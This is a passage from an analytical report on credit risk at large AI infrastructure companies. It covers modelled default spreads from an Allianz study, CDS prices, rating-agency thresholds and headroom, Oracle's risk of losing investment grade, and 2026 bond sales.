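| Volatility up 10 points | 3.18 | 6 |
| All three | 2.64 | 15 |
| All three, but with shares down 30 percent | 2.39 | 23 |
| Shares down 30 percent, volatility up 20 points, debt up 50 percent | 1.71 | 87 |

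All three changes together move the company 1.9 standard deviations closer to default and add 15 basis points, so the study's figures of two standard deviations and about 20 basis points are believable. Most of the effect comes from volatility, and the 10 percent fall in the share price has almost no effect.

A 10 percent fall is not severe. If a share's yearly volatility is 30 percent, one standard deviation for a month is about 9 percent, so the share could fall 10 percent in an ordinary bad month. Meta's shares lost about half their value in the first six months of 2022. Allianz Trade itself estimates that the stock market would fall by up to 30 percent if the AI bubble burst, and shares in the companies at the centre of the bubble would presumably fall further.

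However, replacing the 10 percent fall in share prices with a 30 percent one adds only 8 basis points to the spread if volatility still rises by ten points. Volatility would probably rise more in a crash of that size, and with a 20-point rise the spread reaches 87 basis points. The small rise in volatility is therefore a bigger weakness in the study's scenario than the small fall in share prices.

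In a separate test, Allianz adds leases equal to 150 percent of recognised debt. This raises the average modelled spread by only about 10 basis points, "with wide dispersion across names". The test adds three times as much debt as the severe repricing does but has half the effect.

The two shocks widen the spread far more together than separately. For the hypothetical company, leases of $150 billion add about 3 basis points to the ten-year spread and the severe repricing adds 15, but both together take the spread to about 45 basis points. The leases add little to the spread while the shares are high and steady, but they leave the company much more exposed if the shares fall or become volatile. A lender should therefore include the leases when testing the repricing, because the combination matters most in a downturn.

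Even 10 or 20 basis points can matter to a bond fund. Subran and Ye, who worked on the study of the eight companies, also wrote *Credit risk relocated, not removed* with Hernandez Ortiz. They describe the extra return on investment-grade dollar bonds as only a thin cushion against a 10-basis-point widening in spreads, but add that the whole yield, about 5.2 percent, can largely offset a widening of 30 to 50 basis points. So a fund hit by the study's severe repricing would probably still make money over a year, but less than it would have made from government bonds.

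### Mid-2022 and the effect of AI profits

Allianz calls mid-2022, when technology shares were falling and interest rates were rising, "the natural stress test". The companies had far less debt than they have now, yet the models showed them as vulnerable. Allianz concludes that volatility and the time horizon matter more than interest rates or the level of share prices.

This fits the formula, which divides the whole cushion by volatility and time. Higher interest rates even make a company look slightly safer, because Merton's model assumes that the company's assets grow at the risk-free rate. Raising that rate from 4 to 6 percent lifts the hypothetical company's distance to default from 4.50 to 4.65, although a real company that has to borrow every year would pay more interest on its new debt.

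The comparison also weakens the study's main message. Meta had no bonds outstanding in mid-2022 and sold its first that August, so borrowing can hardly explain why it looked vulnerable. If the models showed high risk when there was little debt, a lender should watch the companies' share-price volatility at least as closely as their leases. The 2022 warning was also a false alarm about default. None of the companies came close to missing a payment, and most of their share prices recovered the following year.

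AI profits would benefit lenders only a little because the modelled spreads are already close to zero and can't narrow much further. With its leases included, the hypothetical company has a ten-year spread of 3 basis points. If its shares doubled in value, the spread would fall by less than 3 points, to 0.4, whereas it would widen by about 42 points in the severe repricing.

If AI profits let the companies stop borrowing, and the average market CDS fee fell from 50 basis points back to the 22 of a year earlier, people who had sold the insurance at 50 would earn 28 basis points a year more than new sellers. That gain is modest, but it is several times what the models allow for.

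### Whether the market has priced the obligations

Allianz says the market "has noted the direction, but not yet the size" of the risk. CDS fees have slightly more than doubled, while the average modelled spread rises six-fold when the models include the obligations.

The modelled spread can be calculated from the multiple and the 10 basis points for leases, both given in the study's summary. If adding 10 basis points multiplies the spread by six, it rises from 2 to 12 basis points, compared with a market spread of 50.

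| | Before | After | Multiple | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average modelled spread (implied) | 2 basis points | 12 basis points | 6 | 10 basis points |
| Average CDS fee | 22 basis points | 50 basis points | 2.3 | 28 basis points |

Lenders are paid in basis points, and by that measure the market has moved almost three times as far as the models' estimates. To rise by the same multiple as those estimates, the CDS fee would have had to reach about 132 basis points. That is more than the 95 to 100 basis points Allianz Research reports for spreads in the broad credit markets, which include many companies with far more debt and far smaller profits.

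The levels of 2 and 12 depend on how Allianz calculated the multiple. It may have compared mid-2026 with the year before, in which case part of the six-fold rise comes from new recognised debt and changes in share prices. If those changes had doubled the modelled spread before the leases were added, it would have risen from 2.5 to 5, and then to 15 with the leases. To end at 50, the spread would have to be about 40 before the leases were added. That is close to impossible if the market's calm about recognised debt is "justified", as the authors say.

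A few companies may also account for most of the rise, as Allianz's remark about wide dispersion and the results for Meta, Oracle and SpaceX suggest. For example, if adding leases raised one company's spread by 70 basis points and the other seven companies' spreads by 1 each, the average increase would be just under 10. The six-fold rise may therefore not apply to companies such as Apple or Nvidia.

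Lenders may still earn too little when the market price is above the modelled one. But older structural models typically explained only 20 to 30 percent of investment-grade spreads. At that ratio, a modelled spread of 12 basis points would correspond to a market spread of 40 to 60, and the actual fee is 50. The fee a year earlier was 22, about eleven times the implied modelled spread of 2, which is unusually generous. The comparison is rough because the 20 to 30 percent comes from research on bonds rather than CDS, but it gives no sign that investors have overlooked the leases.

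Allianz could reply that much of the rise in market prices has nothing to do with default. MUFG (2026) lists record volumes of new bonds and the unexpected timing of sales among the causes of wider technology spreads, alongside the companies' growing reliance on debt. IESE estimates that AI-related borrowing makes up about 30 percent of net new investment-grade bonds in dollars. Investors who already hold plenty of Meta's debt will want a higher spread to buy more, even if they think Meta is as safe as before. But supply and similar causes would have to account for more than 18 of the 28 basis points for the remainder to be smaller than the models' 10. These causes probably also affect CDS less than bonds, although investors who buy CDS to protect large bond holdings do push up the fee.

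Lenders are at least watching the share prices that drive these models. After technology shares dropped in July, MSCI's *What Has the AI Sell-Off Looked like for Credit?* (2026) found that, for every hyperscaler except Apple, credit spreads now tend to widen when the company's shares fall. The spreads moved far less than the shares, which MSCI thinks makes sense because default remains extremely remote for every hyperscaler except Oracle.

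The study's evidence therefore supports the claim that credit quality has worsened, and it shows which companies this matters most for. It does not support the claim that market prices lag behind the risk, because the six-fold rise starts from almost zero. Prices could still lag behind the risk from obligations signed since. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* that by November the European Central Bank counted more than $4 trillion of AI commitments off the companies' books. Each new lease also raises the spread by more as the total grows. If the hypothetical company doubled its leases from $150 billion to $300 billion, its ten-year spread would triple, from 3 to 9 basis points.

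### Assets, cancellations and modelled ratings

One objection to counting the obligations as debt is that they also bring the company useful assets. Leaving those assets out barely changed the hypothetical company's distance to default, and it doesn't change Meta's much either. If Meta's leases count as debt and the leased buildings are valued at zero, its leverage is 27 percent instead of 23 percent, and its distance to default is about a quarter of a standard deviation lower.

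The assets' value in a bad year matters more. Faster chips replace older ones every two or three years, and nobody yet knows what a used chip is worth, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. Buildings and power connections last longer, but their value would also fall if AI companies needed less space.

Some of the companies' own customers have also signed long contracts, which offset part of the risk. 杨 reports from Anthropic's share prospectus that the AI developer has promised to buy at least $114.5 billion of computing capacity from Google, $110 billion from Amazon and $44.9 billion from Microsoft, in contracts that end between 2033 and 2036. Most of these contracts require minimum payments even if Anthropic uses less. However, KBRA rates Anthropic BB+, one notch below investment grade, so the hyperscalers have made firm commitments to landlords and suppliers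 while relying partly on a customer with weaker credit than their own.

The companies could also cancel or renegotiate some of their purchase contracts. This is a good reason to distrust the $2.6 trillion total, but a much weaker reason to distrust the modelled results, which probably count only leases. The eight companies can also be hurt when their customers cancel. Anthropic agreed to buy up to $120.5 billion of computing capacity from SpaceX's AI business by 2029, but after an initial period it can leave with 90 days' notice. SpaceX would still have to pay for the equipment.

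The other common objection is that no agency has given Microsoft an A or Meta a Ba. A modelled grade can change within weeks because share prices became more volatile, whereas agencies try to look past such swings. Opinions differ even within the Allianz group. Its fund-management arm, Allianz Global Investors, saw no significant deterioration in the hyperscalers' underlying credit quality in *The Age of AI Disruption*, although it was also recommending investments in data-centre projects at the time. A modelled grade is best used as a prompt to look more closely at a company, as it has been for Meta, Oracle and SpaceX.

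Finding more obligations does not automatically lead an agency to lower a rating, either. Jones (2026) reports in *Top hyperscalers likely to have more AI-linked debt than now known* that when S&P warned in October about AI debt that outsiders cannot see, its top analyst for the sector saw no need to change any ratings. Eleven days later, S&P cut its outlook on Meta from stable to negative, saying AI investment could keep the company's free cash flow below zero for several years. None of Allianz's three models measures free cash flow.

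## Working out how close a credit rating is to a downgrade

Rating agencies say in advance what would make them lower a company's rating. The conditions usually include a debt-to-EBITDA limit, so a lender can work out how much more the company could borrow, or how far its earnings could fall short, before a downgrade becomes likely. Of the companies in Allianz Trade's study, Oracle is very close to a downgrade on this measure, while Alphabet is far from one.

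### Current ratings and the changes in 2026

Each rating below applied in the month shown, and Moody's may have changed some of its February ratings since.

| Company | S&P rating and outlook | Moody's rating and outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | AAA (September) | Aaa, stable (February) |
| Apple | AA+ (January) | Aaa (January) |
| Alphabet | AA+ (September) | Aa2, stable (February) |
| Nvidia | AA category (January) | Aa category (January) |
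| Amazon | AA (September) | A1, positive (February) |
| Meta | AA-, negative (October) | Aa3, stable (February) |
| SpaceX | BBB, stable (June) | Baa1, stable (June) |
| Oracle | BBB-, stable (July) | Baa2, negative (August) |

Sources conflict on Amazon's rating. *ИИ строят в долг* ("They are building AI on credit") (Antipov, 2026) lists it as AA-, while *Are credit rating agencies getting fed up with hyperscalers?* (Nangle, 2026) gives AA. Nangle is more likely to be right because he draws directly on an S&P report.

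An outlook shows which way a rating may move. S&P assigns a negative outlook when it sees at least a one-in-three chance of a downgrade, normally within two years. It lowered its outlook on Meta from stable to negative on 30 October, and cut Oracle's rating from BBB to BBB- on 9 July. SpaceX got its first ratings on 18 June, days after its shares began trading. Moody's cited the company's "exceptional franchise strength" in rocket launches and satellite internet, according to Euronews (2026). Fitch, the third big agency, rated it BBB+, according to Reuters' *SpaceX gets investment-grade ratings with stable outlook from top agencies*.

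Moody's rates Alphabet one notch lower than S&P does, and Amazon two notches lower. S&P rates SpaceX and Oracle one notch lower than Moody's does. Gaps of one or two notches are therefore ordinary disagreement between analysts. In the study's models, ratings fall by roughly three to six notches on average, well outside that range.

### How a commitment becomes adjusted debt

Rating agencies calculate their own debt figure, called adjusted debt, which includes bonds, loans and leases that have begun. Moody's treats the rent on those leases as interest, which raises EBITDA as well as debt. S&P subtracts most of a company's spare cash from its debt, and Moody's normally does not.

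These choices can change the ratio considerably, so a lender can't compare one agency's ratio with another agency's threshold. Oracle's reported debt of $129.5 billion was about 4.3 times its EBITDA in the year to May 2026, according to Ranganathan in *Oracle Corp goes for high-stakes ratings gamble in AI strategy*. S&P's analyst Andrew Chang put the ratio at 3.6 for the same date, while Moody's had said in February that its measure could temporarily approach 5.

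Moody's adds a lease to adjusted debt when the lease begins. S&P's practice is less clear. PPC Land (2026) reports that S&P added to Oracle's debt the company's $260 billion of leases that had not yet begun, along with $13 billion of purchase commitments, mostly for power. S&P can't have added all of that to the current ratio of debt to EBITDA, because Oracle's reported figures imply EBITDA of about $30 billion, and another $273 billion of debt would push the ratio above 13. S&P probably adds each lease to its forecasts in the year the building opens.

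Chip orders affect a rating mainly through the cash-flow forecast. But S&P does seem to treat long power contracts like debt, since Nangle includes them among the commitments S&P measures against EBITDA.

Guarantees require the most judgement. Moody's normally adds a guarantee to debt if its fair value at the start is large enough to matter. A residual-value guarantee inside a lease has no recorded fair value, so Moody's can't make its usual adjustment. It says it may make a special adjustment instead, based on whether it expects the tenant to renew the lease or to leave and pay out on the guarantee.

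S&P and Moody's disagree about the guarantee on Meta's Hyperion campus, according to IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026). S&P adds nothing to Meta's debt for the guarantee because an outside appraiser valued the campus well above the guaranteed sum. David Gonzales of Moody's told IFR that the accounting does not match "the expected economics of this transaction". S&P's argument is reasonable today, but an appraisal made when demand is strong is weak evidence about a guarantee that pays out when demand has collapsed. S&P has said it could add debt later.

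The effect on Meta is modest. Counting 20 years of Hyperion rent instead of four adds about $27 billion of debt, which raises debt-to-EBITDA by 0.27 for a company with EBITDA of $100 billion. If Meta signed ten such deals, counting all 20 years would raise the ratio by 2.7, several times the room that a very highly rated company usually has before a downgrade.

### Why S&P downgraded Oracle

S&P and Moody's both put Oracle on negative outlook in July 2025. Moody's expected more debt and increasingly negative free cash flow, as *Moody's revises Oracle's outlook to negative amid AI expansion* (2025) reported. S&P then forecast that Oracle would have free cash flow of about $1 billion in the year to May 2026. The actual figure was minus $23.7 billion, according to GlobalCapital's *Bond market could define AI's winners and losers*.

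The main new fact in July 2026 was Oracle's guidance to investors that capital spending would be $90 billion to $95 billion in the year to May 2027. S&P had assumed $60 billion. It raised its forecast of that year's cash deficit from $24 billion to nearly $42 billion, even after counting customers' advance payments, and admitted that "we underestimated the scale of the investments required".

S&P also changed its view of the business. Renting out computing capacity brought in 27 percent of Oracle's revenue in the year to May 2026, and S&P expects that share to reach almost 60 percent two years later. This work needs far more capital than database software, and customers can switch providers more easily. About half of Oracle's $638 billion of contracted future revenue comes from OpenAI, which has to keep raising money from investors to pay its bills. If OpenAI could not pay, Oracle might have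 to find new tenants for its data centres on worse terms. Chang also pointed out that Oracle's leases run for 15 to 19 years, while its customers sign contracts of up to five years.

S&P's forecast for Oracle's leverage had improved by the time of the downgrade. PPC Land reports that it fell from 4.8 to around 4.5, helped by Oracle's sale of $5 billion of convertible preferred shares in February and a planned $20 billion share sale. But the threshold for the old BBB rating was 4, so S&P had already been forecasting a breach without downgrading Oracle. Crossing a threshold evidently prompts S&P to review the rating, and a company can stay above it for some time before the agency acts.

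### S&P's review of six companies

In late August and early September, S&P Global Ratings published a review of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX. *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) gives its main forecasts. S&P expects all six companies to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029. It generally assumes in its models that revenue growth will speed up and capital spending growth will slow in 2028.

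The debt level that could trigger a downgrade depends on a company's business and its current rating. Microsoft risks losing its AAA rating if its debt and debt-like commitments exceed about one year's EBITDA. Oracle's can reach 4.5 times EBITDA before S&P would consider lowering its BBB- rating. Microsoft's limit is stricter because an AAA company must be able to repay through almost any crisis, while a BBB- company needs only an adequate ability to repay.

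Alphabet has the most room below its threshold. Amazon is on course to cross its threshold by 2027 unless its earnings improve or it spends less, though Nangle adds that a committee decides every rating and could find reasons to leave Amazon's unchanged. A downgrade would do Amazon little harm, since Moody's already rated it two notches lower in February and it still sold about $100 billion of bonds in 2026, by Antipov's count.

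Amazon's earnings have since improved. Amazon (2026) reported an operating margin of 13.9 percent for the third quarter, its highest ever, and sales at its cloud business grew 39.3 percent. This makes the projected breach less likely, but operating profit is a poor guide to how much, because the ratio also depends on debt. A company that spends heavily on data centres can have record profits and rising debt in the same quarter.

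S&P's most important admission in the review is that the six companies "don't quantify their returns on investment on AI", even though rating analysts often see plans and accounts that the public does not. S&P suggested that the returns may be hard to work out, or that the companies may prefer to keep them private. It therefore assumes that the investments will pay off. Every ratio in its forecasts divides by EBITDA, and a good part of the future EBITDA depends on this assumption.

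### A headroom calculation

Headroom is the distance between a company's ratio and its threshold. A lender can measure it in two ways:

Room for new debt = threshold × EBITDA − adjusted debt

Earnings shortfall that reaches the threshold = 1 − (debt-to-EBITDA ÷ threshold)

The table applies both of these to two invented companies. The strong one has a threshold like Microsoft's, and the stretched one has Oracle's threshold and the peak ratio S&P forecasts for Oracle.

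| | Strong company | Stretched company |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly EBITDA | $200 billion | $50 billion |
| Adjusted debt | $120 billion | $220 billion |
| Debt-to-EBITDA | 0.6 | 4.4 |
| Threshold | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| Room for new debt | $80 billion | $5 billion |
| Earnings shortfall that reaches the threshold | 40 percent | 2.2 percent |

More borrowing and a fall in EBITDA can together bring a company to the threshold even when neither would alone. If the strong company borrows another $50 billion and its EBITDA falls 15 percent, its debt and its EBITDA are both $170 billion, which puts it at the threshold.

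The shortfall formula needs only the ratio and the threshold, so a lender can apply it to Oracle. At May's ratio of 3.6, Oracle's EBITDA could have fallen 20 percent before the ratio reached 4.5. At the forecast peak of 4.4, EBITDA could fall only 2.2 percent short of the forecast before the ratio reached 4.5. Forecasts for a fast-growing business are seldom that accurate. Suppose the stretched company's EBITDA was $30 billion last year and the $50 billion is a forecast, which means growth of 67 percent. If EBITDA grew 63 percent instead, the ratio would rise to the threshold.

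New debt normally brings new earnings, which the simple calculation leaves out. At a threshold of 4.5, a company can add $45 billion of debt without crossing it if it also adds $10 billion of yearly EBITDA. Oracle's $260 billion of leases would come to about $172 billion of debt if it pays the rent in equal sums over 17 years, discounted at 5 percent. To support that at a ratio of 4.5, Oracle would need another $38 billion of EBITDA a year before rent, which is more than its entire current EBITDA. About $15 billion of the $38 billion would go to the landlords. The debt would also arrive before the earnings, because a lease counts as debt from the day the landlord hands over the building, while the revenue starts only after Oracle has installed the chips and customers have begun to pay.

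S&P would not downgrade Oracle for a ratio above 4.5 in a single quarter, since Chang said it could act if the company "sustains" a higher ratio. S&P could also downgrade Oracle with the ratio below 4.5 if it stops believing that the company is on course for positive free cash flow by its 2029 financial year, or if it becomes more pessimistic about the AI industry.

### What would happen if Oracle lost investment grade

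Another one-notch cut by S&P would take Oracle to BB+, which is junk. Investors call a company that drops from investment grade to junk a fallen angel. Oracle has about $117 billion of bonds in the Bloomberg index of US investment-grade corporate bonds, and The Next Web's *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade* ranks it as the index's second-largest borrower outside finance, after Amazon.

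A cut by S&P alone would not remove those bonds from the index, because Bloomberg uses the middle of the three agencies' ratings. In August Moody's had Oracle at Baa2 and Fitch had it at BBB, so one of them would also have to lower it by two notches. That could take a while, but both have reason to downgrade Oracle. Fitch said in February that it might do so if debt stayed above 3.5 times EBITDA, or above 4 times with rents included. Lindsay Tyler, a credit analyst at Morgan Stanley, saw a risk that a second agency would lower Oracle to the lowest investment-grade notch by the end of 2026, and called a fall to junk a medium-term risk.

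If two agencies rated Oracle as junk, its bonds would leave the index at the end of that month, and funds that copy the index would have to sell them. Many insurers and pension funds could keep the bonds, but insurers would have to hold more capital against them, so some would sell. The buyers would mostly be high-yield funds. The US high-yield market is worth roughly $1.5 trillion, and Oracle would make up nearly 8 percent of it, but many of these funds limit how much they hold of any one company. When Ford lost investment grade in March 2020, about $36 billion of its debt was affected, less than a third of Oracle's amount. The selling might be gentler than the size suggests, though, because Oracle's bond prices already allow for some of the risk and investors have had months to prepare.

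A downgrade would raise Oracle's interest bill slowly, because most of its existing bonds pay a fixed rate regardless of rating. If Oracle sold shares to cover $20 billion of its $42 billion deficit and borrowed the other $22 billion, each extra percentage point of interest on the new debt would cost it $220 million in the first year, which is small compared with its EBITDA of $30 billion.

A downgrade could hurt Oracle more through contracts that refer to its rating. Ranganathan reports that the rating affects the interest on a $10 billion credit line and the funding of a Michigan data-centre campus with $14 billion of debt. Oracle has warned that a downgrade could change the terms of its data-centre leases. Milwaukee Neighborhood News Service reported that Oracle also sued Wisconsin's utility regulator over new credit requirements for data-centre operators. If Oracle had to post more cash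 with landlords and utilities, it would have less for construction.

S&P believes that Oracle is firmly committed to staying investment grade and would sell more shares if necessary. Oracle can do so, but its share price halved between June and early August, to $129. Raising $20 billion at that price would take about 155 million new shares, twice as many as in June. Existing shareholders would bear the cost of that dilution, which is good for lenders as long as the shareholders tolerate it.

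### The obligations that S&P may not see

S&P's thresholds are useful only if S&P knows what the companies owe, and Mark Habib warned in October that it may not. Jones reports that some arrangements do not appear in the companies' disclosures, and that S&P may never learn of an obligation if it does not rate the deal that creates it. Habib was thinking mainly of cases where a hyperscaler in effect guarantees a data centre or a smaller AI company.

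Habib did not estimate the missing amount, but a lender can still work out how much would matter. In the example, $20 billion of unseen guarantees would use up a quarter of the strong company's room for new debt, but would be four times the room the stretched company has. Unseen obligations are therefore mostly a danger to ratings that already have little headroom. These obligations would also tend to come due together. S&P warned in its September review that one company's default could affect everyone who had lent to it, guaranteed its assets or was waiting for it to pay.

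Habib saw no need to change any ratings yet. He considered disappointing profits the biggest danger to the ratings, and said S&P might reconsider if the spending began to look unsustainable, either because the companies increased it further or because competition became too intense.

S&P's estimates of the six companies' AI spending have risen further. Its late-summer review put the total at more than $7 trillion from 2025 to 2030. Its outlook for 2027, which EconoTimes' *S&P Warns AI Buildout Could Raise Credit Risks in 2027* (2026) reported on 4 December, puts it at more than $8 trillion for the same period, with more than $1.4 trillion in 2027 alone. S&P still expects enough investor demand to finance the construction, though weaker borrowers may have to pay more. It names high debt, complicated financing, slow adoption by customers and falling prices for AI output as the main risks to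 AI-related credit. S&P will be watching AI revenue, bond yields and energy costs.

### Why ratings have moved less than the models

The study's models lower Microsoft's rating by two whole categories and Meta's by one, but S&P has left Microsoft at AAA and has so far changed only its outlook on Meta.

Much of the gap comes from timing. The study adds all the leases at once, while the agencies add each lease when it begins, along with the earnings they expect from the building. If Meta's EBITDA is around $130 billion a year, adding its $246 billion of discounted leases to its debt today would raise debt-to-EBITDA from 0.7 to 2.6. But some of those leases start as late as 2036, when Meta's earnings should be larger. An agency that looks a few years ahead counts only part of the increase. That approach suits buyers of three-year bonds better than buyers of 30-year bonds.

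Habib said S&P designs its ratings to take a longer-term view. This makes practical sense, because if ratings followed share prices, investors with minimum-rating rules would have to sell after every bad month and buy back later at higher prices.

There is a strong case for not downgrading most of the companies yet. KBRA's *AI Credit* (2026) found that six of the seven it studied had debt below 1.5 times EBITDA, even with leases included. These companies can also cut back on construction or, as Alphabet did to raise $85 billion, sell shares. A downgrade today would assume that they will keep spending even if the revenue does not come, but their managers might well stop.

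Oracle is the best evidence that ratings lag. Koharki (2026), in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, quotes S&P's analysts as saying on a call in July that Oracle's financial ratios were not currently investment grade. They kept the rating because they expected cash to come in during the third to fifth years of Oracle's contracts and wanted to give the company "time to prove their business case". Koharki, who teaches accounting at Purdue University, thinks S&P's forecasts are too optimistic. S&P expects Oracle's debt to rise 412 percent from the 2022 to the 2028 financial year, but its interest costs to rise only 271 percent. That implies Oracle's average interest rate will fall by more than a quarter even though its credit is getting worse.

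The interest figures are less damning than they look, because a company that borrows heavily late in the year has the debt on its balance sheet at year-end but has paid only a few months' interest on it. The forecasts are a bigger problem. The DESK's *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells* (2026) reported earlier in the year that S&P expected the five largest cloud companies to reach $1 trillion of yearly capital spending by 2029. By August, S&P expected more than $1.3 trillion in 2027. SpaceX had joined the group by then, but it can't account for most of the change. S&P's analysts said on the July call that they were always "playing catch up" with these plans. If an agency keeps underestimating spending, it will also underestimate debt, and its ratings will be too high until it corrects them.

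The agencies' record also gives lenders reason to doubt their ratings. The Information notes that Moody's and S&P rated securities full of risky mortgages among the safest investments before the 2008 crisis. Borrowers still pay for most ratings, and the vehicle that borrowed for Hyperion hired S&P to analyse its debt. The Information nevertheless considers S&P's detailed work on Hyperion a hopeful sign that agencies can restrain the boom. IFR reports that S&P's opinion helped Meta keep the debt out of its ratios and made such deals more attractive to other companies, which makes that view harder to accept.

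The agencies' view of Microsoft and Alphabet is more convincing than the models', because the modelled fall depends on adding years of future rent to today's debt, and both companies could absorb results far below expectations. The models were more useful as a warning about Oracle. S&P was forecasting leverage well above its own threshold before it acted, and the rating now depends on cash flow that S&P does not expect to turn positive until 2029. Meta falls between these cases. The study's Ba looks too low for a company with debt of less than one year's EBITDA, but Meta's leases are growing by tens of billions of dollars a quarter, and S&P has already warned that it may lower the AA- rating.

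## Judging whether bond prices pay for the risk

Investors reprice credit risk every day, while an agency may take months to change a rating. On 29 October 2026 Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds, its first investment-grade sale in the US in more than nine years, as Azhar (2026) reported in *Microsoft expects to raise $25 billion in US bond sale, source says*. Its terms are a good place to start because S&P and Moody's both give Microsoft their top rating, so few companies can borrow at lower rates.

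### From a spread to a default rate and a price loss

Two short formulas turn a spread into something a lender can use:

Implied yearly chance of default = spread ÷ share of the money lost in a default

Price loss = duration × rise in the spread

Duration is the percentage by which a bond's price falls when its yield rises by one percentage point. It is higher for longer bonds because the buyer keeps earning the old rate for more years. The table applies both formulas to three of the ten bonds Microsoft sold. The interest rates and spreads come from *Microsoft Returns to the Bond Market to Fuel Massive Capital Spending Plans* (Atkins, 2026). The default rates assume that lenders lose 60 percent of their money when a borrower defaults.

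| | Five-year | Ten-year | 30-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rate | 5.20 percent | 5.55 percent | 6.25 percent |
| Spread over Treasuries | 45 basis points | 65 basis points | 95 basis points |
| Implied yearly chance of default | 0.75 percent | 1.1 percent | 1.6 percent |
| Duration | 4.4 | 7.6 | 13.5 |
| Price loss if the spread rises 50 basis points | 2.2 percent | 3.8 percent | 6.7 percent |
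| Rise in the spread that cancels a year's extra income | 10 basis points | 9 basis points | 7 basis points |

The ten-year bond's implied default rate of 1.1 percent a year adds up to about a 10 percent chance of default over its life, and the 30-year bond's rate adds up to 38 percent. Nobody expects Microsoft to be that likely to default, and historically fewer than one in a hundred AAA companies have defaulted within ten years. The implied rate is a break-even rate. A lender who keeps the ten-year bond to maturity will on average do better than with a Treasury if the true chance of default is below 1.1 percent a year. Most of the spread compensates lenders for things other than default, mainly the risk that the bond will be hard to sell or will fall in price.

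The duration formula slightly overstates large losses. If the spread on the 30-year bond rose by 50 basis points, the exact loss would be 6.4 percent.

The last row matters most to a fund that reports its value every day. The 30-year bond pays more than the ten-year, but its price is so much more sensitive to the spread that a smaller rise wipes out a year's extra income. Within a day of the sale, on 30 October, each of the three bonds traded 2 to 3 basis points wider after Amazon and Intel published disappointing updates. That cost holders of the 30-year bond about 0.3 percent, or roughly four months of extra income.

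### What the study says lenders earn

Allianz puts the spread, the yield lenders earn above Treasuries, at under 1 percent a year on five-year bonds and around 2 percent on ten-year bonds. Judging by the terms of Microsoft's sale, five-year Treasuries alone paid about 4.75 percent in late October. A pension-fund trustee who mistook the spread for the whole return, as Analist.nl did, would think the bonds paid a fifth of what they do.

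The ten-year figure looks too high for an average. Oracle's bond due in 2036 paid 205 basis points over Treasuries on 20 July, during a sell-off, according to 财联社's *AI信贷市场已现“恐慌迹象”？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Even if Oracle and SpaceX both paid 205 and the other six companies paid 100, which is well above what Microsoft paid in October, the average would be only 126. Allianz may have been describing the weaker borrowers, or longer bonds. If the true average was closer to 1 percent than 2, Allianz has a stronger case that lenders earn too little.

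### The rise in CDS prices

Oracle probably accounts for most of the rise in the study's average CDS price, from about 22 to about 50 basis points. Oracle's price jumped from below 50 to roughly 200 basis points, according to the US advisory firm Real Investment Advice, which argued in August that the credit worries were overwhelmingly about Oracle. If the average gives eight companies equal weight, a 150-point rise at one of them adds about 19 points to the average, or two-thirds of the 28-point increase.

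The starting figure of 22 is also unreliable. The Swiss banking group Syz notes that CDS on companies such as Meta and Alphabet barely traded in late 2024, and that the market for big technology companies grew quickly only in the last months of 2025. SpaceX was still private in mid-2025 and probably had no CDS then. If Allianz added it later, the average would have gone up without any company becoming riskier.

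By the end of October, credit concerns extended beyond Oracle. InternetUA's *Microsoft уперше за дев'ять років виходить на ринок облігацій* (2026), a Ukrainian report that cites Bloomberg, gives CDS prices of 54 basis points for Microsoft, 116 for Meta and about 275 for Oracle. Microsoft's debt therefore cost more to insure than that of the average company in the study had a few months earlier.

The price of insuring Oracle's debt against default kept rising. It closed at a record 198 basis points on 17 July, according to 赵's *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高*, and reached 356 by 25 November, according to 东方财富网's *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换（CDS）上涨17个基点至356个基点的历史高位* (2026). Three days later, Duprey's *The Cost of Insuring SpaceX and Oracle Against Default* (2026) reported that SpaceX's price was at a record too. On 4 December Oracle's price rose another 21 basis points to 385, and its shares fell 7.8 percent. BriefTea's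 summary of a Reuters report, *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*, links the rise in the insurance price to news that OpenAI had missed its fourth-quarter revenue goal by nearly 20 percent.

| Company and date | CDS price in basis points | Implied yearly chance of default | Implied chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, late October | 54 | 0.9 percent | 4 percent |
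| Meta, late October | 116 | 1.9 percent | 9 percent |
| Oracle, 17 July | 198 | 3.3 percent | 15 percent |
| Oracle, late October | About 275 | 4.6 percent | 20 percent |
| Oracle, 25 November | 356 | 5.9 percent | 26 percent |
| Oracle, 4 December | 385 | 6.4 percent | 27 percent |

These are also break-even rates that assume a 60 percent loss. If Oracle's database business were still worth a lot after a default and lenders lost only 40 percent, the 4 December price would imply a break-even rate of 9.6 percent a year.

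Bond investors and CDS sellers were charging about the same for Oracle's credit risk. Oracle's bonds due in 2031 yielded 8.47 percent on 4 December. An investor who bought them and paid 3.85 percent a year for CDS protection would have kept about 4.6 percent, close to what a five-year Treasury had paid in late October.

### Borrowing in 2026

Brill listed the year's bond sales on 30 November and wrote that every major hyperscaler except Microsoft had issued debt, but Microsoft had sold bonds in October. With that sale added, Brill's dollar figures total $183 billion, close to Atkins' count of $182 billion for the same five companies.

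| Company | Sold in dollars, 2026 | Sold in other currencies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $63 billion | About $36 billion | About $99 billion |
| Alphabet | $45 billion | About $35 billion | About $80 billion |
| Meta | $25 billion | None listed | $25 billion |
| Microsoft | $25 billion | None listed | $25 billion |
| Oracle | $25 billion | None listed | $25 billion |
| All five | $183 billion | About $71 billion | About $254 billion |

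SpaceX and Nvidia also sold $25 billion of bonds each, bringing the total for seven of the study's eight companies to at least $304 billion in eleven months. These figures exclude borrowing through special-purpose vehicles such as the one that financed Hyperion.

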